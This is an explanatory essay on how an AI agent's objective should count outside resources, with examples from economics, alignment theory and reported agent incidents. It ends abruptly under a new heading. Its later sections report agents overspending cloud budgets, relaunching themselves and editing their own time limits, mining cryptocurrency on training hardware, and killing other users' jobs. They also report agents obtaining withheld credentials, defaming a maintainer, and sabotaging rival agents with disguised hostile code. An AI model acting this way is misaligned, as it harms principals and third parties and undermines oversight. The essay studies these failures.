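# How a bounded task should count the outside resources an agent spends on it

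## What counts as a resource outside the task?

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. Most current agents pair a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, runs it in a loop and enforces limits on it. People give these agents bounded tasks, such as fixing a fault, booking a trip or tidying a folder. Doing a task uses computing time, money, disk space and people's time, most of which could have been used for something else. The instruction rarely mentions these resources. How an agent's objective should count them is partly an engineering question about budgets and partly an old question in economics about scarce resources and losses that fall on bystanders.

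A developer at a software company might ask a coding agent just after lunch to repair a failing program by 5 pm. The agent can spend tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and by which its supplier usually charges. It can also rent machines through the company's cloud account and run the program on a test cluster, a group of linked computers that other teams use for their tests.

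The developer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom it does the task. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests also deserve weight. The other teams look like third parties here, though that depends on whether the principal is the developer or the developer's whole company.

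The task objective is the rule that scores the result. For the repair, the score could be 1 if the program passes its tests by 5 pm and 0 otherwise. In other tasks, the objective may be a written instruction, a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better) or the reward a model receives in training. The task boundary separates what the task assigns to the agent, such as the faulty code, from everything else. An outside resource is anything useful outside that boundary that the agent can use up, occupy or damage. In the repair, this covers nearly everything the agent touches except the faulty code.

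In economics, the opportunity cost of a resource is the value of the best alternative use that somebody gives up when the agent spends it. If the agent holds a company's computing cluster from two until four, and another team would have used those hours to test a release, the opportunity cost is the value of that testing. This is true even though the company already owns the machines and pays about the same whether they are busy or idle. If nobody else wanted the cluster that afternoon, the opportunity cost is close to zero, however much the company paid for the machines.

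An external cost is a harm or expense that an agent's action imposes on someone or something its objective does not count. Economists normally use the term for harm to an uninvolved third party, such as the people who live downwind of a factory. The term covers more for an agent, because a pass-or-fail objective leaves out even the principal's own money. If the objective is "tests pass by 5 pm", a $400 cloud bill is an external cost even though the developer's employer pays it. The bill stops being external if the designer changes the objective to subtract it from the score.

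A budget is the amount of a resource that the principal allots to the task. A cap is a limit that something other than the agent enforces. An instruction to "spend no more than $50" sets a budget, which the agent may misjudge and overrun. A cloud account that refuses every request past $50 imposes a cap. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* gives advice on both. Before a long-running agent starts, its operators should write down a token budget, a time limit, a test for when the work is done, and conditions under which continuing is pointless. An agent that delegates to helper agents must also pass on its remaining budget, or the limit will stop holding as soon as it delegates.

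### Four kinds of resource

The agent's own computation is the easiest resource to count. The principal pays for the tokens and waits while the model produces them, and the supplier keeps an exact tally. But someone still has to decide which activities count. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models divide one budget among several problems, deducts one unit for each command that computes towards a solution or checks one, such as compiling a program or running a local test. Commands that inspect the surroundings, move files into place or record an answer are free, and some of them still work after the budget runs out. Under those rules, a coding agent could read the whole code base twice without using any of its budget, but running its tests five times would use five units, even though the reading might well take more tokens.

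The next group of resources is the principal's money and machines, whose cost the company bears. The company gets a bill for its cloud account, but only at the end of the month, which is little help with a task due at five. Using machines the company already owns adds no bill, only an opportunity cost. The developer's attention also belongs in this group, and I know of no commonly used way to measure it.

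 Each question the agent asks uses some of that attention up, and so does each page of output that the developer has to check.

The test cluster belongs to a different class of resources, those that the agent shares with others or that others own. This class also includes public websites, free online services and the time of engineers in other departments. The burden of using them falls mostly on people who never dealt with the agent. It is only partly measured, since the cluster's scheduling software may log how many machine-hours the agent took, but no log records that another team's release slipped by a day. The harm also depends on the time of day, because a cluster that is idle at lunchtime may have a queue by four. The agent's access rights don't settle what it may take, because, as *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out, agents on shared infrastructure routinely have permission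 to do more than anyone has delegated to them.

Lasting assets are the hardest to account for because their effects continue after the task ends. If the agent gives itself administrator rights on the cloud account to read one log file, those rights remain after the repair ends at 5:01, and the company bears the risk that an intruder will use them or that a later mistake will do more damage because of them. Snapshots and logs left on a shared disk similarly cause little trouble that day but become a problem for whoever next runs short of space, though disk use is at least metered.

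Other people's goodwill is also a resource outside the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that offered a change to a software project and was turned down because an AI had written it. The agent looked up the maintainer, a volunteer, and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Its task was to contribute code, but it targeted a named person's public reputation. The post harmed the maintainer first, and it may also make the project less welcoming to the next person who offers it AI-written code. An agent can also use up goodwill without attacking anyone. If the repair agent sends urgent messages to five engineers at four o'clock, all five may help but answer more slowly next month.

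### Internal and external budgets

A simpler division comes from *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found in experiments that agents were too optimistic when predicting how much of a budget they still needed. An internal budget covers the computation from the model's own reasoning. If *c*ₜ is the number of new tokens in turn *t*, a task of *T* turns uses *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T tokens, and this sum must not exceed a cap *B*. A run that exceeds the cap stops there and counts as a failure.

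An external budget covers the resources that an agent's actions commit outside the task, such as money, time and inventory. A single number is usually not enough, so the budget counts each resource separately on every turn and sets a limit for each. In the simulated warehouse that Lin and colleagues built, the limits apply to dollars, weeks and "item-weeks" (one item stored for one week). The resources also interact. Holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and drawing credit provides cash now but requires repayments later.

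In the repair example, tokens fall under the internal budget, while cloud dollars, cluster hours and the time left until five fall under the external one. Tool calls are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list them with tokens as internal in one passage and treat them as using external resources in another. Both readings are defensible, because the command that starts a test run may take thirty tokens to write, and the run may then occupy forty machines for an hour.

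The division sorts costs by where they arise, not by who pays. Tokens are internal in this sense, but they are still an outside resource because the principal could have spent the money on something else. An external budget is also different from an external cost. Cloud spending capped at $50 has an external budget, but the principal may bear all of it. The other teams' delay is an external cost, and neither budget includes it unless somebody adds it to the list and finds a unit to measure it in.

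### Is restarting the cluster part of the repair?

At 4:15 the agent has a patch that looks right, but the cluster has hung and can't start the test run. The agent's account has permission to restart the cluster, which would take ten minutes. The restart would also kill every job that the other teams have running, including one that began that morning.

The restart is arguably part of the task. The developer asked for a working program, nobody can tell whether it works without testing it, and in many companies whoever finds a hung machine restarts it. But the developer mentioned only a program, not a cluster, and the jobs belong to people who hadn't agreed to the restart.

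OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls for the user and the model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money, data and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. It suggests a record with fields for a latest time and a maximum cost. The model must stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, but it should ask for a wider scope if that would substantially improve the result. Askell and colleagues similarly write that a model fixing one bug should point out others it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

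OpenAI has since loosened a related rule, on controlling side effects. The October 2026 version of its Model Spec moved the rule from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This may change little in practice, since users could already agree to a wider scope. Both versions leave a gap in the cluster case, because the developer can consent for themselves but may have no standing to consent for the other teams.

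A formal definition does not remove the choice either. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it either changes something (files, running processes, network connections) or reads sensitive data. A restart changes running processes, so whether it is overeager depends entirely on whether the prompt authorises it. That question remains open because authorisation can be implicit.

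Their experiments show how much a written boundary helps. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on two otherwise identical versions of each task, only one of which included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. No runs went out of scope with the paragraph, compared with 17.1% without it. The scaffold also mattered. Across 500 scenarios, OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, while three more permissive products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. So prompt writers and scaffold builders both set the boundary, whether or not they think of it that way.

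Asking can also cause problems. If the developer is in a meeting until five, a question at 4:15 could mean missing the deadline. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counts 276 reports (4.2%) of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 (1.2%) of agents asking when they should have acted. The counts suggest that people complain more often about agents asking too little, but they don't measure how much harm each failure did.

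It also matters who the principal is. The restart kills the same jobs either way, but if the principal is the whole company, the loss is its own, and the restart trades one team's afternoon against another's. If the principal is the developer, the loss falls on third parties. An agent with permission to restart the cluster must also decide whether a particular restart is worthwhile, such as one for a first test of the patch or one for a fifth run that would raise its confidence from 98% to 99%.

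The objective could handle that loss in several ways. It could ignore outside spending, but then the agent would restart the cluster whenever doing so made a pass by 5 pm even slightly more likely. It could forbid the spending, but a ban on every outside resource would include tokens, and the agent can't make the repair without them. It could set a limit, such as one restart and $50 of cloud time. Or it could apply a penalty, subtracting something from the score for each job the restart kills. Which of these should a bounded task use, and for which resources?

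## Why can a finite task absorb unlimited resources?

If an objective ignores outside spending, even a small job can absorb unlimited resources. Suppose a developer wants one program repaired by five o'clock. There is nothing left to gain once the program works, but an agent that maximises its expected score is maximising the probability that it works. That probability never quite reaches 1, so the agent can use every machine it can reach to try to raise it.

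### The broom and the cauldron

The usual illustration is Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives the broom a goal that seems too modest to cause a flood. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.

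This task looks bounded because it concerns a single cauldron, nothing after 1 pm counts, and the score can't go above 1, so a second full cauldron would add nothing. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is different because every further paperclip raises the score.

Filling a cauldron can absorb unlimited resources because the broom can't be certain that it has finished. The broom chooses its actions by the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full. The water level looks right, but the broom's camera may be faulty, or it may falsely remember emptying a bucket. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, a reasoner should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim that evidence could overturn. The broom's probability of success might therefore be 0.999, and one more bucket would raise it slightly.

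Let π₁ be the plan of filling the cauldron and stopping. Plan π₂ adds a spare bucket, π₃ also sets a second broom to watch the level, and the series continues with ever more elaborate precautions. If each one helps at all, then

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < … < 1

where E[U | π] is the expected score under plan π. Each plan takes more effort than the one before and ranks higher. An endless series of this kind has no best plan. If supplies are finite there is a best plan, but it uses everything that could help. Arbital reserves the word "task" for goals that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, as well as in limited space and time, and the broom's objective fails on effort.

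A deadline only partly limits an agent's use of resources, because it restricts how long the agent can work but not how many machines it can run at once. A repair agent with 45 minutes left could rent 500 machines and run the same tests on all of them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, correct any fault, and test again. The benefit of each test shrinks quickly, but the agent continues as long as it gives up nothing it values by acquiring the resources and no other action has a higher expected utility.

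A test adds to the score only if the agent can act on the result, since, as Bostrom notes, information that could never affect a decision has no value. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites a general result, Good's theorem, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, though its value can be zero. An agent therefore has reason to keep checking forever only if there is always another possible fault that one more check could reveal and the agent could still fix. For a real program, that seems a fair assumption for the first dozen checks but doubtful by the thousandth.

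### The repair in dollars

Suppose a correct repair is worth $1,000 to the company. The program doesn't work at the start, so the chance of failure is 1. A "check" means running the tests and fixing whatever they reveal. Each check divides the chance of failure by 10, so after *n* checks the expected value of the repair is 1,000 × (1 − 10⁻ⁿ) dollars. The first check adds $900, the second $90, the third $9 and the fourth $0.90.

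If checks cost the agent nothing, it never stops checking, because each check still adds some value. The tenth adds less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The gains total at most $1,000, but the agent would spend any amount of other people's money to collect the last fraction of that.

Now suppose the objective subtracts $1 for each check. The third check is still worthwhile because it gains $9, but the fourth would gain only $0.90. The agent therefore stops after three checks, with a net expected value of $996, compared with $995.90 after four.

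In this example, having some price matters more than getting it exactly right. The agent stops after one check at $100 a check and after five at one cent, so cutting the price by a factor of 10,000 adds only four checks. The number changes so little because each check gains much less than the one before. If each check only halved the chance of failure, the agent would make nine checks at $1 each and sixteen at one cent. In both cases, the price has to apply to the resource the agent actually uses. An agent that is charged for tokens but not for cluster time has a reason to run the tests repeatedly instead of reading the code.

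### Settling for good enough

Another approach leaves the costs out and changes the decision rule. An agent that *satisfices* accepts any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces this idea for AI agents to the economist Herbert Simon's work in 1956. In Arbital's version, the broom may carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. In the repair example, one check gives a 90% chance of success and two give 99%, so the agent could stop after two. Under this rule, a plan with a 99.99% chance is no better than one with 95%, so there is no longer an endless series of better plans.

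This removes the incentive to spend more without adding one to spend less. As Arbital points out, a broom that floods the whole workshop has also filled the cauldron. Similarly, an agent that rents 500 machines for the repair still passes the 95% threshold. If it picks an acceptable plan at random, or takes the first one it finds, it may well choose a wasteful one. The designer could tell it to take the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, but that still requires counting them.

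A threshold can also make an agent more drastic on a hard job. Suppose the fault is so hard to fix that every modest plan has at most a 90% chance of success. If the rule requires a 95% chance, only extreme plans qualify, such as taking over the whole cluster. The agent must then choose an extreme plan unless it may also give up or ask for help.

Delegation brings back the problem of unlimited resource use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that an agent can reliably satisfice by building a powerful helper that maximises. Arbital describes a similar problem with an agent's own components, since a routine that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" has no natural stopping point even if the main goal does. This can happen in ordinary coding work, where agents already delegate to helper agents. The main agent might follow a 95% rule but still tell its helper to make absolutely sure that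 the tests pass.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that satisficers are indifferent to resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) compares a small set of possible outcomes with a larger one that contains several copies of it. For most ways of assigning utilities to the outcomes, a satisficer is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. Resources usually widen the range of outcomes an agent can reach, so plans that keep or gain resources have an advantage. But this is a tendency across many possible utility functions, and we can't use it to predict what a particular repair agent will do.

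*Quantilization* is a more careful form of mild optimisation, in which alignment researchers try to build agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. The designer starts from a base distribution of plans, for instance one that weights each plan by how likely a human engineer is to use it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top 10% of the distribution and draws one plan from that part at random.

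This is attractive because it limits expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of the base distribution has an expected cost at most ten times that of drawing from the whole distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. The limit holds because keeping a tenth of a distribution can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as it was. If human engineers cause an average of $2 of damage to other teams during a repair, the top-10% quantilizer causes at most $20 on average, even if nobody has told it about the other teams.

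A quantilizer's weakness is that it depends entirely on the base distribution. If engineers at this company often restart a hung cluster without asking, the quantilizer may do so too. Taylor also showed that quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary plans tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the guarantee because the increases in probability multiply. Over three decisions in a row, each drawn from the top tenth, a particular sequence of choices can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a long agent run contains hundreds of decisions.

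MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid handing its work to a maximiser if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That defence was probably stronger in 2015, before agents routinely launched other agents. Quantilization also does not encourage an agent to use fewer resources. The plans most likely to succeed are often the most thorough, and thorough plans tend to use a lot of resources.

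### When the score leaves something out

An agent that isn't penalized for extra checks will keep spending resources on them, but the cauldron argument doesn't establish how much damage this does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that damage with a model in which everything a person values competes for the same limited resources.

In their model, a state of the world *s* is a list of *L* numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. The person's true utility *U* rises with every feature. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every feature, so once *C*(*s*) = 0, the agent can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature has a floor below which it can't fall. The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only *J* < *L* of the features and rises with each of them. It then moves the world through possible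 states until the proxy is as high as it can go, or grows without limit. The results apply to any method of optimisation because the model doesn't specify how the agent searches.

The running example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimises. As the system optimises, true utility rises for a while, then levels off and falls. The best allocation gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that drives diversity and well-being down to zero ends with about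 7.07 for each of the other two, a total of about 14.1.

If the optimisation settles at some state, every feature missing from the proxy must be at its lowest possible value there. If one were still higher, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

That may be tolerable if the floor is high. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. For every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with true utility of at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually takes true utility below *u*, however low *u* is, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

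The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score in the set, which exists because the set is compact. From there, the agent can again reduce an omitted feature a little and increase a counted one. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so it must lie outside the set, where true utility is below *u*. An agent that keeps improving the proxy must therefore eventually leave the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, there is an incomplete proxy that the agent can optimise fully while true utility keeps returning to *u* or above.

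A simpler sufficient condition relies mainly on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase uses. Each feature's sensitivity must never rise as the feature grows, and it must tend to zero. *U* and *C* must also each be a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and each additional unit of any feature must use at least some minimum amount of resources.

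For example, suppose each check in the bounded repair task takes one block of cluster time from the other teams. They barely notice the first block, but each further block multiplies their total loss by ten.

| Checks | Expected value of the repair | Other teams' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $900 | $1 | $899 |
| 2 | $990 | $10 | $980 |
| 3 | $999 | $100 | $899 |
| 4 | $999.90 | $1,000 | −$0.10 |
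| 5 | $999.99 | $10,000 | −$9,000.01 |

Two checks are best for the company as a whole. If the agent's objective contains only the value of the repair, each row scores higher than the last, even though the fifth check adds only nine cents of value and costs the other teams another $9,000.

The theorem requires a proxy that keeps rising, but a pass-or-fail score stays at 1 once the program works, however often the agent tests it. Because the agent is uncertain whether the program works, each useful check still raises the *expected* score. An agent with a finite goal can therefore behave like one with an endless goal.

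"Arbitrarily low" describes the limit, however. Other teams' losses, such as an afternoon or a release date, are finite, and most real losses probably grow more slowly than tenfold per check. The first two checks also left everyone better off on balance. An incomplete objective can work well for some time, as long as something stops the agent before the added harm exceeds the added benefit.

### Correcting the objective along the way

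Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the loss. In one, the agent keeps every feature that the proxy omits exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy matches true utility for the features it includes. But the agent would have to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. Side-effect penalties try to get around this difficulty.

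In the other, interactive remedy, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because an agent could destroy an enormous amount of a feature the proxy omits within a single interval in return for a tiny gain. The only safe response to that risk is to switch the agent off immediately.

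The remedy works if the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from omitted features only what it needs to increase the counted ones. The person puts the *J* features with the highest current sensitivity into the proxy. Near the current state, the agent moves resources from things the person values less to things the person values more, so true utility rises. When the balance changes, the person chooses again. True utility keeps rising until the *J* + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. A developer who looked at the repair after the second check would see that cluster time had become worth more to the other teams than to the repair, and would change the objective.

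Combining the two remedies works even better. At each interval, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the agent holds everything else fixed. If *U* is concave and *C* is convex (again a form of diminishing returns), this process converges to the best possible state.

All of this assumes that the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person can react, and that it doesn't obstruct corrections. The first condition is hard to meet for an agent that can start 500 machines in a minute while the developer is in a meeting until five.

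### From spending to acquiring

AI researchers have long argued that agents would try to obtain resources beyond those they can already reach. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. More computing power and money would help it win, so it would develop subgoals of acquiring them. Nothing in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects agents to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

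Bostrom generalised this as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom argues that acquiring resources is one of these, even for agents with limited final goals. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to calculate better plans for it or to defend it. It might keep acquiring them despite steeply diminishing returns, as long as acquisition kept getting easier.

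Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the claim into a theorem. They divide the world into regions and let the agent's utility be the sum of its utilities in each. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, can extract resources there without a lasting loss of resources, and can use them to achieve more utility elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. In their toy example, regions consist of cells set to 0 or 1, and the agent can burn a cell for energy and use the energy to flip another. As long as there is enough left to improve elsewhere, the agent burns all, or all but one, of the cells in the region it is indifferent to.

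A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. The agent still takes the region's resources if it gains more elsewhere by doing so than the region's state could ever matter to it. A little care is therefore more likely to protect the region when the task is bounded than when it is open-ended. After three checks, the repair agent can gain at most $1 more, so it would leave the other teams' jobs alone if its objective valued them at even $2. The chess robot can always play another game, so its possible gains have no such limit.

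The main objection is that a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help with many aims, yet most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Gallow also models an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, but does find one towards choices that leave less to chance. That bias is close to what keeps the broom fetching water.

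The objection refutes any claim that all goals lead to acquisition. But it helps the other teams only if their losses are costs to the agent, because Gallow defines a cost as something the agent doesn't want. The time needed to become a billionaire is a cost to the person who would spend it, but another team's cluster time isn't a cost to an agent whose objective ignores that team. Even the milk example is less safe after the delivery, because an agent with no other goals then loses nothing by repeatedly checking that the milk arrived.

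Acquiring resources can also endanger the task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that extra options can't lower the best expected value an agent can attain if they are free and leave its existing options intact. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response. If the agent already has a 99.9% chance of success, more checks can add at most 0.1 percentage points. If seizing the cluster carried a 1-in-500 risk that an administrator would suspend the agent before it delivered the repair, the agent would lose about 0.2 points, so it would do better to stop. But this only discourages spending that somebody might notice or that might break something the agent needs, and quietly taking a few extra machine-hours carries almost no such risk.

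Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that real agents have several goals and don't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying its aim was to save lives and avoid needless harm. This is some evidence that language models bring other values to a badly specified goal, but an answer to a hypothetical question is a weak guide to what an agent does halfway through a long task. The case is also easy, because a model needs only a rough sense of right and wrong to reject giving everyone tumours. Declining a fifth test run on a shared cluster is harder, because the model has to know, or ask, who is waiting for the machines.

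## What has gone wrong when agents ignored outside costs?

Agents have run up large bills, killed other people's computing jobs and broken into another company's systems while working on tasks that required none of this. The harm fell sometimes on the agent's principal, sometimes on other users of the same machines, and sometimes on outsiders. Who is harmed affects how soon anybody notices, because a principal eventually gets a bill, while a colleague whose job was killed may never find out why.

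### When the principal paid

In May 2026, a person using the name JertLinc told an AI agent to join and index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes what happened from the members' side. The agent first asked the administrators to complete its registration, because its instructions kept it from writing code in shared repositories. It said it had only until the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide.

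Indexing a network of this kind involves port scanning, which means sending short messages to many addresses to see which services respond. Many DN42 members don't mind, because a scan shows them how their network looks from outside and can reveal a badly configured firewall. But under DN42's policies, anyone who scans is expected to announce it on the mailing list, let people opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

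The agent had full access to the operator's cloud account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it decided the scan needed five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and other services. It chose this setup to scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity in case something failed. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

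The extra capacity helped very little. One address block under discussion, fd00::/8, contains 2¹²⁰ addresses (about 1.3 × 10³⁶). If each probe takes up 84 bytes, a 20-gigabit connection can send about 30 million a second, and covering the block once would take more than 10²¹ years. Any useful index therefore has to start from a list of addresses known to be in use, and a small server can work through a list like that. The plan makes sense only for an agent that counts nothing but speed and reliability. Like the broom's spare bucket, the spare machines slightly raised the chance of finishing the job, in this case before the key expired.

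Overcaution explains only a small part of the bill. Amazon's list price for a machine of that size is about $2.15 an hour, so five of them cost roughly $260 a day, or 4% of what the operator owed. The duplicates, the other services and the outgoing traffic presumably made up the rest. DN42 members may have added to the bill. Lan Tian describes them wasting the agent's outgoing traffic and trying to trap it with "tarpits," programs that feed automated visitors endless worthless pages.

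The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". The members banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part. The operator paid the invoice, but the episode also used up volunteers' time, and the rule shut out any better-behaved agent that someone might have sent later.

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company spent far more in far less time. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) brought it to wider notice. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) sets out the sequence. The company had asked the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts and allowed it to read and change its billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted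 empty value in a record, and its formatting tool failed. It kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls to expensive online services in under an hour.

That comes to at least four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. The agent also disrupted live business transactions, and the $50,000 doesn't include their value. No attacker was involved, and the company stood to gain one corrected record.

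Runaway use of resources predates these two cases. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, an early system for automating research. It once edited its own code so that the program kept launching itself. On another occasion its experiments ran past their time limit, and it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The AI Scientist was a research prototype, whereas the agents in 2026 had a credit card and a company's billing records.

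A team at Alibaba reported a stranger case from the training of an agent called ROME, which diverted some of its training hardware to mining cryptocurrency. The hardware's owner lost computing time and had higher running costs. It is hard to see how mining could have helped with the training tasks, so this case is weaker evidence than the DN42 scan that agents use excess resources to make success more certain. It fits better with the looser point that when a reward doesn't count computing time, nothing in the reward discourages an agent from wasting it, whether or not the waste achieves anything.

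### When other users of the same system paid

An incident at Anthropic closely resembles the restart in the repair example. A researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has given only to selected organisations, to end one evaluation on a server that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful about this, the model took down all similar evaluations, including every other user's. The only gain was ending one useless job, which a narrower command would have done without affecting anyone else's work.

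Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists this among several "reckless" actions by early versions, some of which used up other kinds of outside resource. In several cases, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In another, it posted code it was preparing for a colleague on a public website, which the colleague hadn't wanted. Confidentiality is a lasting asset in the sense used earlier, because nobody can restore it once the task is over. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

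Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes similar behaviour in a later model, Mythos 5. Agents running on it stopped other agents that shared their files and rate limits. A rate limit caps the number of requests a service accepts in a given period, so when agents share one, stopping an agent leaves more requests for the others.

Agents can do similar damage without stopping anyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

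A small example shows why each agent has a reason to ask more often. Suppose two agents share a queue that accepts jobs in proportion to how often each one asks. If both ask 15 times a second, each gets half the places. An agent that doubles its rate gets two-thirds. If the other doubles its rate too, each is back to half, but the system must handle 60 requests a second instead of 30. If handling requests takes up bandwidth that the jobs need, both agents get fewer jobs done than before. Neither gains by returning to 15 requests a second alone, because its share would fall to a third.

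In the DN42 case, the agent's spending raised its chance of success at least a little, but in the job queue, the extra requests cancelled one another out. Human users can also crowd a shared system, but Anthropic expects agents to do it more abruptly because copies of the same model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started on a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Similarly, if one agent decides to send 30 requests a second, the others probably will too.

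Anthropic's larger game-building experiment shows that agents can also crowd a shared body of code. Swarms of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. The 80 agents running on an older model, Opus 4.6, opened 980 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code) but closed few of them. Many conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files with other agents and kept getting changes accepted. Avoiding a shared resource keeps agents from damaging it, but here it also meant that they barely worked together.

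The most hostile behaviour came from a test in which the tasks themselves conflicted. Anthropic based it on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had four hours to convert the same Python program, each into a different language, and none knew at first about the others. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing competing processes, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work. The resources at stake were the shared machine and the work that the other two agents had already done for their own users.

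Over 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest or never settled. In some runs, a Mythos agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. In several others, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers handed the program to the winner. This ended the damage, but two users didn't get what they had asked for, and no human had agreed to that.

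### When outsiders paid

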